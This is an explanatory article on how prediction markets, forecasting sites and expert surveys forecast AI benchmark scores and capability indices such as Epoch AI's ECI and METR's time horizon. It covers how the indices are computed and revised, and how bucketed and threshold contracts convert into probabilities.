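# How prediction markets forecast AI benchmark scores and capability indices

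## What these questions ask, and who asks them

Forecasters on several websites and in several surveys predict what scores AI models will have reached by a given date on published measures, usually benchmarks or capability indices. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A capability index is a single number, usually computed from many benchmark results, that is meant to express how capable a model is. Some forecasters bet real or play money, while others state a probability and are later scored on their accuracy. Their forecasts give an estimate of how fast AI is improving, which anybody can check when the date arrives.

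Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a typical example. Manifold is a website where people trade on future events with play money, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to rate AI models. The question splits the possible scores into eight ranges, or buckets: below 155, six five-point ranges between 155 and 185, and 185 or more. It stays open until 31 December 2026.

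A trader buys shares in one of the ranges. Each share pays one unit of Manifold's currency (mana) if the final value falls in that range and nothing if it doesn't. On 19 April 2026 a share in the 170–175 range cost 0.28 mana, so a hundred shares cost about 28 mana (slightly more in practice, because buying raises the price) and will pay either 100 mana or nothing. A trader who puts the chance at 35% expects to get back 35 mana on average and has a reason to buy, while one who puts it at 20% has a reason to bet against the range, which lowers the price. Because trading moves the price towards the traders' estimates, people read a price of 0.28 as a probability of 28%. The reliability of that probability depends on who is trading, and only 28 people had traded on this question by that date.

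Together, the eight prices form a probability distribution, which shows how likely each range is, with chances that add up to 100% apart from rounding. In April the four ranges below 170 totalled about 28%, the 170–175 range was at another 28%, and the three ranges from 175 upward totalled 45%. The median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, was in the 170–175 range, because the running total from the lowest range upward passes 50% there. That range was the most likely of the eight, but the outcome still had about a 72% chance of falling outside it. Prices also change over time. On Manifold the 175–180 range was at 19% on 25 March and had risen to 26% within four weeks.

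Resolution is the decision on which outcome occurred, under rules that the question's author publishes in advance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, will resolve the ECI question. He will use the highest score that Epoch AI has reported as of 31 December, with some discretion if the index's meaning has changed by then. Shares in the winning range will pay one mana each, and the others will be worthless. Traders can sell before resolution at the current price.

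### The measures

The ECI is one of a few measures that come up repeatedly. The benchmark questions in a 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, covered five others: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes each of the five.

- The ECI, in Epoch AI's own description, combines many benchmarks on one scale so that models remain comparable after single benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate models.
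- The time horizon, from the AI-testing organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, either 50% or 80%.
- An Arena score is a rating computed from people's votes between pairs of anonymous model answers.
- FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, with Tier 4 as its hardest part.
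- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems in the programming language Python.
- OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 that of human experts.
- The Remote Labor Index gives the share of a set of remote-work projects that AI can automate.

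### Four settings

On Manifold, anyone can open an account, receive 1,000 free mana, which can't be converted to cash, and write a question and later resolve it. Manifold says its traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progression, and argues that play money is enough to produce useful forecasts. The forecasts appear as prices on ranges or thresholds. The ECI question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* and *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* belong to a set that matches AI Digest's survey for 2026. Another question, *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, has eighteen thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and every threshold the record passes pays out. The crowds are small, with between 20 and 30 traders on each of the other three questions.

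Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts of the same kind for real money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, described their growth from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume by January 2026. Most of that volume has nothing to do with AI. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. In June 2026, Accrue's listing *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* showed a total of about $95,000 on five Polymarket thresholds for the Arena score, with $38 traded in the preceding day. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* showed about $58,000 from 189 traders. By comparison, one Polymarket question about how often Elon Musk would post in a single week had $686,000 on it, so there has been little money to win on AI measures. Both listings take the usual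 form, a yes-or-no question about whether the number reaches a stated value, and a reader who wants a full distribution has to combine several such contracts.

Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading. The site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. For a question about a number, each forecaster draws a distribution over the whole range of values, as one bell curve or a weighted mix of several. After the question resolves, the forecaster's score depends on the height of the curve at the actual value.

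Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out a logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes overconfidence heavily. On a yes-or-no question, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if not. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe. They can earn a public track record and, in tournaments, a share of a cash prize. The combined forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, with a one-in-four chance of a score below 52% and the same chance of one above 78.5%. A larger group of 143 people forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a set of questions with a deadline of September 2026.

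Surveys are the most old-fashioned of the four settings, and their results depend most on who was invited. AI Digest found the 421 respondents to its 2025 survey mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and as expecting a lot from AI. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist by 2030. The choice of questions was also slanted. About half of the survey dealt with benchmarks related to AI research and development, because it was meant to track a worldview in which AI systems automate that research and progress then speeds up.

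Respondents got a place on a leaderboard and a dated record of their predictions. The organisers seem to value the record most. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the following year's survey, gives the usefulness of pre-registering forecasts as the reason for repeating the exercise. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in 2025, reviewed her answers and concluded that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmark scores and much too bearish about AI companies' revenue.

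The survey's combined forecast for each question is the median of all respondents' medians. It is fixed once the survey closes, which for 2026 was on 25 January. Forecasts on the matching Manifold questions have continued to change since then.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its respondents far more deliberately. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has run monthly surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three, with 339 experts. *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Their incentive is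 mostly reputational, as the institute intends to track whose predictions prove most accurate.

On numerical questions, panelists give a median, a 25th percentile (the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. Using these values, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between people, which a median of medians doesn't show.

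### Why a number, and not only a date for AGI

For years the standard question about the future of AI has been when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, that asked both this and a numerical question. The median expert's year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The time-horizon forecast therefore looked probably too low within 18 days of the survey opening, while it may take a quarter of a century to score the AGI forecast.

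Quick feedback also helps individual forecasters, who rarely get it within a month when they predict the date of AGI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that her month-old forecasts for 2026 already felt much too conservative.

A published number also leaves less room to argue about what happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, has described LEAP's aim as replacing overconfident proclamations with precise predictions. One LEAP question shows how hard that is without a published measure. It described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030. No index can settle which came true, so the institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would pick each one. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario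 as a 23% chance. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability (a candidate everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win), and the institute corrected its wording. A question about the highest ECI score can have other problems, but it is unlikely to have this one because a published number settles it.

The prices can also be compared with a trend. Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out. A line with that slope reaches about 169 at the end of 2026 if it is drawn through OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024), and about 171 if it is drawn through OpenAI's o3 (147.1 in April 2025). These lines are rough, but they suggest that buying shares in the ranges from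 175 upward is more or less a bet that progress is speeding up. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* lists how fast the time horizon would have to double to reach each range. Eight hours corresponds to a doubling about every seven months.

One worry is that people may forecast what is easy to score rather than what they want to know. Epoch AI concedes part of this. The tasks in RE-Bench are tidier and give quicker feedback than most real AI research, so a high score does not imply that AI can automate that research. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still be decades apart on AGI if one of them thinks the benchmarks are a poor proxy for it. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about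 as well as those who expected them later.

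## How the indices are built and why past values change

The number that settles Manifold's ECI question will be an estimate. Epoch AI computes it from its own test results and those of other organisations, and recomputes the whole index as new results arrive, so even old models' values change. The Arena score and METR's time horizon are also estimates. A percentage score such as FrontierMath's is simply the share of tasks solved, but it can't rise above 100%.

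### Percentage scores

On most benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks a model solves. If the answer key contains mistakes, the real maximum is somewhat below 100%. The minimum can be above zero, because guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options per question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Scores on that version of the test can rise by at most two more points, so forecasters who expect rapid progress can hardly give a different answer from those who expect little.

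*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to a measuring instrument with a limited range. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, although o3 is clearly the better model. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well and other models hardly at all. If the difficulty varies a lot, the test covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

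### How the ECI links models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give each model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. One formula links the three to the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

An S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% relates a model's capability to its benchmark score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a few points of capability.

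Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so they have to be estimated from whatever scores exist. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

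This method can compare two models with no benchmarks in common, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. The comparison is less reliable when there are few links, so a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. Some of these results come from developers' own reports, and developers may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad.

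The method resembles item response theory, which places test-takers and exam questions on a common scale. The ECI differs mainly in using total scores instead of answers to individual questions, because many benchmarks don't publish those answers. Ho and colleagues point out an odd consequence of this, which is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index.

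The fit doesn't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving the slopes. Setting the scale therefore requires fixing two values. The paper fixes WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. On the paper's scale the two models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

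These anchors help readers interpret the ranges on Manifold. A model that scores 170, for example, is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI treats equal gaps in score as equally impressive, at least in theory, and considers a single score meaningless without another to compare it with.

### An example with two benchmarks and three models

Epoch AI has published scores for both anchor models and OpenAI's o3-mini on two mathematics benchmarks. The easier one is OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of an American school competition, and the other is FrontierMath without Tier 4. "Medium" and "high" are settings for how long a model reasons before it answers.

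| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 1% | 130 (fixed) |
| o3-mini (high) | 77% | 11% | unknown |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 87% | 25% | 150 (fixed) |

First, we find each benchmark's curve, assuming for simplicity that it passes exactly through the two anchor models' scores. Solving the formula for α(C − D) gives the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. For OTIS Mock AIME, that is ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 for GPT-5 and ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These values are 4.49 apart and the models are 20 points apart, so the slope is 4.49/20, or 0.224. The curve crosses 50% at 141.5, which is the benchmark's difficulty. The same steps give FrontierMath a slope of 0.175 and a difficulty of 156.3.

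o3-mini's 77% on the easier benchmark corresponds to a capability of 146.9, but its 11% on FrontierMath corresponds to 144.3. The capability that minimizes the total squared error across both scores is about 146.4, where its expected scores are 75% and 15%.

Epoch AI's own value for o3-mini at the time was 140.5, about six points lower. Two benchmarks are clearly too few to reproduce the real index, which fits each curve to dozens of models instead of two and also uses o3-mini's results on other benchmarks.

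The example also shows how a model's value can change without the model being retested. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME at its "high" setting. Replacing 87% with 91% in the table makes the curve steeper and lowers the difficulty to 140.6. The best estimate for o3-mini then falls from 146.4 to 145.3, although its own scores have not changed.

On the FrontierMath curve from the example, capabilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 give scores of about 5%, 25%, 66%, 92% and 98%. The four equal steps add roughly 20, 41, 26 and 7 percentage points. A forecaster will guess too low by extending a straight line from the first step and too high by extending one from the second. The exact figures depend on a curve drawn through only two models, but any benchmark that follows an S-shaped curve has this problem.

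The ECI has no maximum score, but the benchmarks it depends on do. Going from 97% to 99% on the same curve takes about six points of capability, as many as going from 36% to 64%. A couple of errors in the answer key could hide or create a difference of that size. Once a benchmark is saturated, harder ones are needed to distinguish the best models.

The harder benchmarks are also the newest, and few models have done well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks for this reason. As stronger models get mid-range scores on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty changes, and so do the estimated capabilities of the models tested on it.

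### How exact an ECI score is

Epoch AI measures the uncertainty by resampling. It draws scores at random from the data, with repeats, and refits the statistical model. After many rounds, the middle 90% of the results form the interval. Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI record used 500 rounds on data from 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June, held the record in that data with 162.5. Its interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, which overlaps three of the five-point ranges on Manifold.

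GPT-5.1 had a much narrower interval, from 148.6 to 150.8, probably because it is close to an anchor. The two anchor models have no interval because every round resets them to 130 and 150. Above 150, the record-holders' intervals widen to 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 Pro, 5.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. Forecasters are betting on scores well above 150, where the index is less precise.

The record is also the highest of several uncertain estimates. In the September data, the top four models were within 1.5 points of each other. Among models this close, an overestimated one is more likely to rank first than an underestimated one, so the record is probably a little too high on average.

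The intervals don't account for any error from describing a model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability would suggest and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness". *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some tasks that any person can do are hard for AI models. A specialised model can get a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so people who write questions about the general index have to specify it.

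If models have different strengths, the choice of benchmarks affects the result. When Ho and colleagues left out random subsets of benchmarks a hundred times, the estimated yearly rise in the record was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units, or about 10 to 15 ECI points. They also checked whether developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units (about three ECI points) higher on benchmarks that a major developer had reported than on benchmarks that none had, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a similar gap. The S-shape matters much less, since a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% fitted the data about as well.

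### Arena scores

The Arena score uses the same type of curve, but a model's opponent is another model and not a benchmark. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games, treats each visitor's vote as a game. It gives each model a rating *R* and turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

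A model rated 100 points above its rival should win 64% of the votes between them. With a 200-point lead it should win 76%, and with a 400-point lead 91%. A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings affect these probabilities, so the overall level is arbitrary, as it is for the ECI.

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, so a model can gain votes by writing that way. The Arena therefore also computes a style-corrected rating, using a formula with separate terms for differences in length and formatting to remove their effect from the rating. A model's corrected and uncorrected ratings can differ, so a contract has to specify which one it uses.

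Arena ratings have no upper limit. A forecaster can make a rating threshold easier to judge by converting it to a win rate. To be rated 100 points above the current leader, a new model has to win about 64% of its votes against that leader. This is hard if both models already answer most visitors' questions well, because some of the votes will be close to coin tosses. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that a rating converts only to chances of winning within the contest, so a higher Arena score doesn't show how many more tasks a model can do. Epoch AI leaves ratings of this kind out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

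### METR's time horizon

METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. For every model it fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, with the logarithm of the task length on the horizontal axis. If *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *t* the length of a task, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The exponent *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

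The lengths of METR's tasks limit the horizons it can measure reliably. The estimate is good when a model succeeds at some of the long tasks and fails at others. When the model succeeds at nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Manifold's question on the best 50% horizon in 2026 has thresholds up to 50 hours, so how the upper ones resolve depends on METR's progress in building longer tasks as well as on the models.

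The horizons also change after publication. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, enough to drop a model below one or more thresholds when they are closely spaced.

Time horizons and ECI scores are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability values and the logarithm of the horizon, and it explained about 85% of the variation. On that line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI put the figure at about five points when it launched the index. If the relation still holds, moving up one range in Manifold's ECI question corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, and a trader with very different views on the two questions should have a reason.

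### How far published values have moved

The table compares earlier ECI values with those that Epoch AI computed from its data of 1 September 2026. The first three earlier values come from the Epoch AI scores in the worked example, and the fourth comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The last two are rounded numbers from news reports by Tech Jacks Solutions (GPT-5.5 Pro) and ProPakistani (Claude Fable 5).

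| Model | Earlier value | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | 161.7 | about +3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 | about +1.5 |

Most of these changes are small compared with the intervals, as one would expect from new data. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably in part because of a change in method that AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* describes. Epoch AI used to score each setting of a model separately and now uses the model's strongest results across all settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 previously scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. It now has a single score higher than both, perhaps because newer test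 results also count.

Revisions to GPT-5.5 Pro's score matter more for the bets. Its score of 159 was in Manifold's 155–160 range. ProPakistani gave the score as 160 by the time Claude Fable 5 overtook it, and in September it was 161.7, well inside the next range. A shift of that size in late December could move the record into another range without any new model, and the question's rules would then determine which value counts. Epoch AI also leaves open whether it will keep its two anchors, and new ones could change every score on the scale at once.

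Measuring how far a new model is ahead therefore requires taking both values from the same edition of the index. Subtracting a value published in an earlier edition from a new one mixes the models' progress with Epoch AI's revisions. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead, it was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in that day's edition. Using GPT-5.5 Pro's original value of 159 would have made the lead look twice as large.

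Other indices have the same problem. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on version 4.3 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same model at 57, and the four extra points probably come from a revision of the index. Such a revision can also change how models rank, because each model's score rises or falls depending on how well it does on the tests added or removed. The 57 applies only to Astra at maximum reasoning effort. At low effort it scores 43, so a question about this index needs to specify the reasoning effort as well as the version.

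## Turning a number into buckets and thresholds

An ECI score can take any value, but a share on Manifold pays out either in full or not at all, so the question writer has to divide the scale into ranges that people can bet on. The choice of ranges affects how much we can learn from the prices and may also affect what people predict.

### Three forms of the same question

Manifold's ECI question uses buckets that don't overlap and that cover every possible value, so exactly one pays out. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* works the same way with ten buckets: below 3 months, eight half-month steps from 3 to 7 months, and more than 7. In March 2026 the four buckets below 4.5 months were priced at 18, 18, 17 and 17%, and the other six totalled 29%. Traders mostly doubted that the doubling time would be 4.5 months or longer, but they had little idea which of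 the four lower buckets was right.

A ladder consists of several yes-or-no contracts, each on whether the number reaches a different threshold. Kalshi had a three-contract ladder on the Arena score for the first half of 2026. Solflare's *AI capability growth before July?* listed the contracts in June at 99% for a score of at least 1500, 87% for at least 1525 and 67% for at least 1550. These prices add up to more than 100% because several contracts can pay at once. A record of 1530, for example, would pay holders of the first two.

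The third form is a continuous distribution, as in the Metaculus question on the best FrontierMath score of 2025. Nobody had to choose bucket edges in advance, and a reader can calculate the probability of any range or threshold from the forecasters' combined curve.

Exchanges can use one legal template for both buckets and thresholds. In a filing with the US derivatives regulator, Kalshi (2024) described a contract on whether the gap between OpenAI's best model and Google's would be "above/below/between" a given number of Elo points, the unit of Arena-style ratings. Because the contract depends on a gap, shifting the whole rating scale up or down doesn't affect it.

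For a trader, buckets and thresholds differ mainly in convenience. Someone who expects fast progress, but has no view on exactly how fast, can buy one threshold contract, while on Manifold's ECI question they have to buy several buckets. On 19 April 2026, one share in each of the three buckets from 175 upward cost about 0.45 mana in total and would pay 1 mana at any score of 175 or more, just as a threshold contract at 175 would.

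### Converting one form into another

Let F(x) be the chance that the final value is below x. The other forms follow from it:

chance of at least x = 1 − F(x)

chance of a value from a up to b = F(b) − F(a)

With buckets, F(x) is the sum of all the buckets below x. With a ladder, each price is already a value of 1 − F(x), and subtracting neighbouring prices gives the buckets in between:

price of the bucket from a to b = price of "at least a" − price of "at least b"

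Kalshi's ladder implies a 1% chance of a record below 1500, 12% for 1500–1525, 20% for 1525–1550 and 67% for 1550 or more. The median is above 1550, but the prices don't show how far above.

A higher threshold should never cost more than a lower one, because any score that reaches 1700 has also reached 1650. Suppose "at least 1650" cost 12 cents and "at least 1700" cost 15. The subtraction would give a negative number, and a trader could buy "yes" on 1650 for 12 cents and "no" on 1700 for 85, paying 97 cents in total. Below 1650 only the "no" pays a dollar, from 1700 upward only the "yes" does, and in between both pay. The trader makes at least 3 cents before fees, whatever the score.

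Prices can obey this rule and still make little sense. On 25 April 2026, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score of at least 1600* listed Polymarket's other contracts for the end of the year at 100 cents for 1500, 54 for 1550, 12 for 1650 and 10 for 1700. Orrery had the 1600 contract at 27 cents. Subtraction gives these chances:

| Record Arena score by 31 December | Implied chance |
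|---|---|
| Below 1500 | 0% |
| 1500–1550 | 46% |
| 1550–1600 | 27% |
| 1600–1650 | 15% |
| 1650–1700 | 2% |
| 1700 or more | 10% |

The prices imply that a record above 1700 is five times as likely as one between 1650 and 1700, which is hard to justify. The listing showed no trading volume for either contract, so the odd shape is probably due to neglect. Each contract in a ladder trades separately, so the prices are consistent only if someone corrects them.

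Converting buckets or thresholds into a median takes an extra assumption, because the prices say nothing about where in a bucket the value will fall. The usual one is that the probability is spread evenly within each bucket. If the running total passes the desired share q in the bucket from a to b, then:

value = a + (b − a) × (q − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a))

On Polymarket's ladder, this puts the median at about 1557.

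The same assumption gives bucket probabilities when only a few points of a published curve are available. Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a FrontierMath score below 51.98%, a 50% chance of one below 65.73%, and a 75% chance of one below 78.45%. A score of 60% is 58% of the way between the first two points, so F(60) is about 39.6%. The same calculation between the second and third points puts F(70) at about 58.4%. A bucket from 60 to 70% would therefore have had a probability of about 19%.

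Some Manifold questions also display an expected value, which is the average of the buckets' midpoints weighted by their prices. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?*, on a benchmark of software problems, gave an expected score of 86.2%. Using midpoints of 45, 55 and so on up to 95 reproduces this number exactly. The median from the same prices is about 88.4%. The expected value is lower because a few traders' bets on scores below 70% lower the average far more than the median. Comparisons between forecasts should therefore use the same statistic for each.

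### Choosing the edges of the ECI question

A natural way to choose bucket edges is to start from the trend. The ECI record was 154 on 18 December 2025, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. In her forecasts for 2026, Ajeya Cotra put its recent growth at 15.5 points a year. Another year at that rate would bring the record to 169.5, and her median forecast was 169. Epoch AI later calculated growth of 14 points a year, which would bring the record to 168.

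Manifold's buckets fit this projection well. The lowest edge, 155, is one point above the December record. The middle edge, 170, is half a point above the projection and has four buckets on either side. Each five-point bucket covers about four months of progress (3.9 months at 15.5 points a year and 4.3 months at 14).

The projection is almost exactly on the edge between the 165–170 and 170–175 buckets. Even a forecaster who is certain that the trend will continue can't choose between them, because half a point in either direction decides which one pays. A bucket from 167.5 to 172.5 would have been a much clearer bet on the trend.

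Bucket width is a compromise. A year of normal progress and a year of almost none could end in the same 15-point bucket, but with one-point buckets people would mostly be betting on measurement error. Even the five-point buckets are narrower than Epoch AI's 6.5-point interval for Claude Fable 5. Narrow buckets also leave few people betting on each one when the market is small.

### Equal steps and unequal steps

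Equal spacing suits the ECI because Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, and the record score has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. Other measures need different spacing.

Equal steps in a percentage score do not represent equal amounts of progress. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* has ten-point buckets between 30 and 90%, plus one below 30% and one from 90 to 100%. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, going from 80 to 90% takes exactly twice as much added capability as going from 50 to 60%. In May 2026, traders gave the two highest buckets 12% and 4%, compared with 30% for 60–70% and 27% for 70–80%, even though the two highest cover a much larger range of capability.

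The time horizon has the opposite problem, because it has no maximum and keeps doubling. If it doubles every four months, going from 10 to 20 hours takes four months, while going from 40 to 50 hours takes less than six weeks. Bucket edges at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours would each be four months apart. People's uncertainty about such quantities also tends to be a matter of ratios. Cotra's median for the longest 50% time horizon in 2026 was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The 80th percentile is 16 hours from the median and the 20th is only 9, but both differ from it by a factor of about 1.6. Interpolation should use ratios too, so the halfway point of a bucket from 20 to 40 hours is about 28 hours rather than 30.

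A question about the doubling time seems to avoid this difficulty, but its half-month steps are quite uneven in another way. When Cotra made her forecast, the longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon a year later follows from the doubling time d in months:

horizon after a year = 4.8 hours × 2^(12/d)

| Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 77 hours |
| 3.5 months | 52 hours |
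| 4 months | 39 hours |
| 5 months | 25 hours |
| 6 months | 19 hours |
| 6.5 months | 17 hours |
| 7 months | 16 hours |

The bucket for doubling times of 3 to 3.5 months covers a 25-hour range of horizons, and the bucket for 6.5 to 7 months covers about an hour and a half. Traders on Manifold struggled to convert between the two. One wrote that a three-month doubling time would require a horizon of about 43 hours by late November, then corrected the figure to 85. Another expected 19 to 24 hours by the end of the year and couldn't tell which bucket that implied. Nineteen hours is 3.94 times the starting value, or 1.98 doublings, so each doubling would take about six months.

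Even a correct conversion is only approximate for this question, because the official doubling time comes from a line fitted to the logarithms of all the record horizons in the 12 months before the latest record. Two years that both end with a 20-hour horizon can therefore have different doubling times, depending on whether the horizon rose steadily or jumped in December. A trader calculated that the doubling time would have been 3.7 months if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6.

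Buckets of mixed widths are easy to misread because a wider bucket can get more probability just by covering more scores. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions. The record was 38.3% shortly before the question opened. The question's buckets are five points wide between 40 and 55% and ten points wide between 55 and 75%, presumably to give more detail near the record. In an early forecast, the crowd gave a 34% chance to a score of 50–55%, 45% to 55–65% and 21% to 65–75%. The 55–65% bucket got the most probability, but it is twice as wide as the 50–55% bucket. On average, the crowd gave 6.8% to each percentage point of score between 50 and 55, and 4.5% to each point between 55 and 65.

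### Open ends and exact edges

The lowest and highest buckets usually have no outer limit, so that some bucket pays whatever happens. These open-ended buckets work well as long as they contain little of the probability. A ladder has the same open ends below its first threshold and above its last, and fast progress can put most of the probability above the last. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* showed an Arena ladder for the end of 2025 with thresholds at 1500, 1550 and 1600. In December they cost 12, 3 and 2 cents, which left 88% of the probability below the lowest threshold. Prices near zero were unsurprising with only weeks left. Half a year later, Kalshi's ladder for July had steps of 25 points and ended at 1550, with 67% of the probability above that. Another contract at 1600 would have been more useful than the one at 1500.

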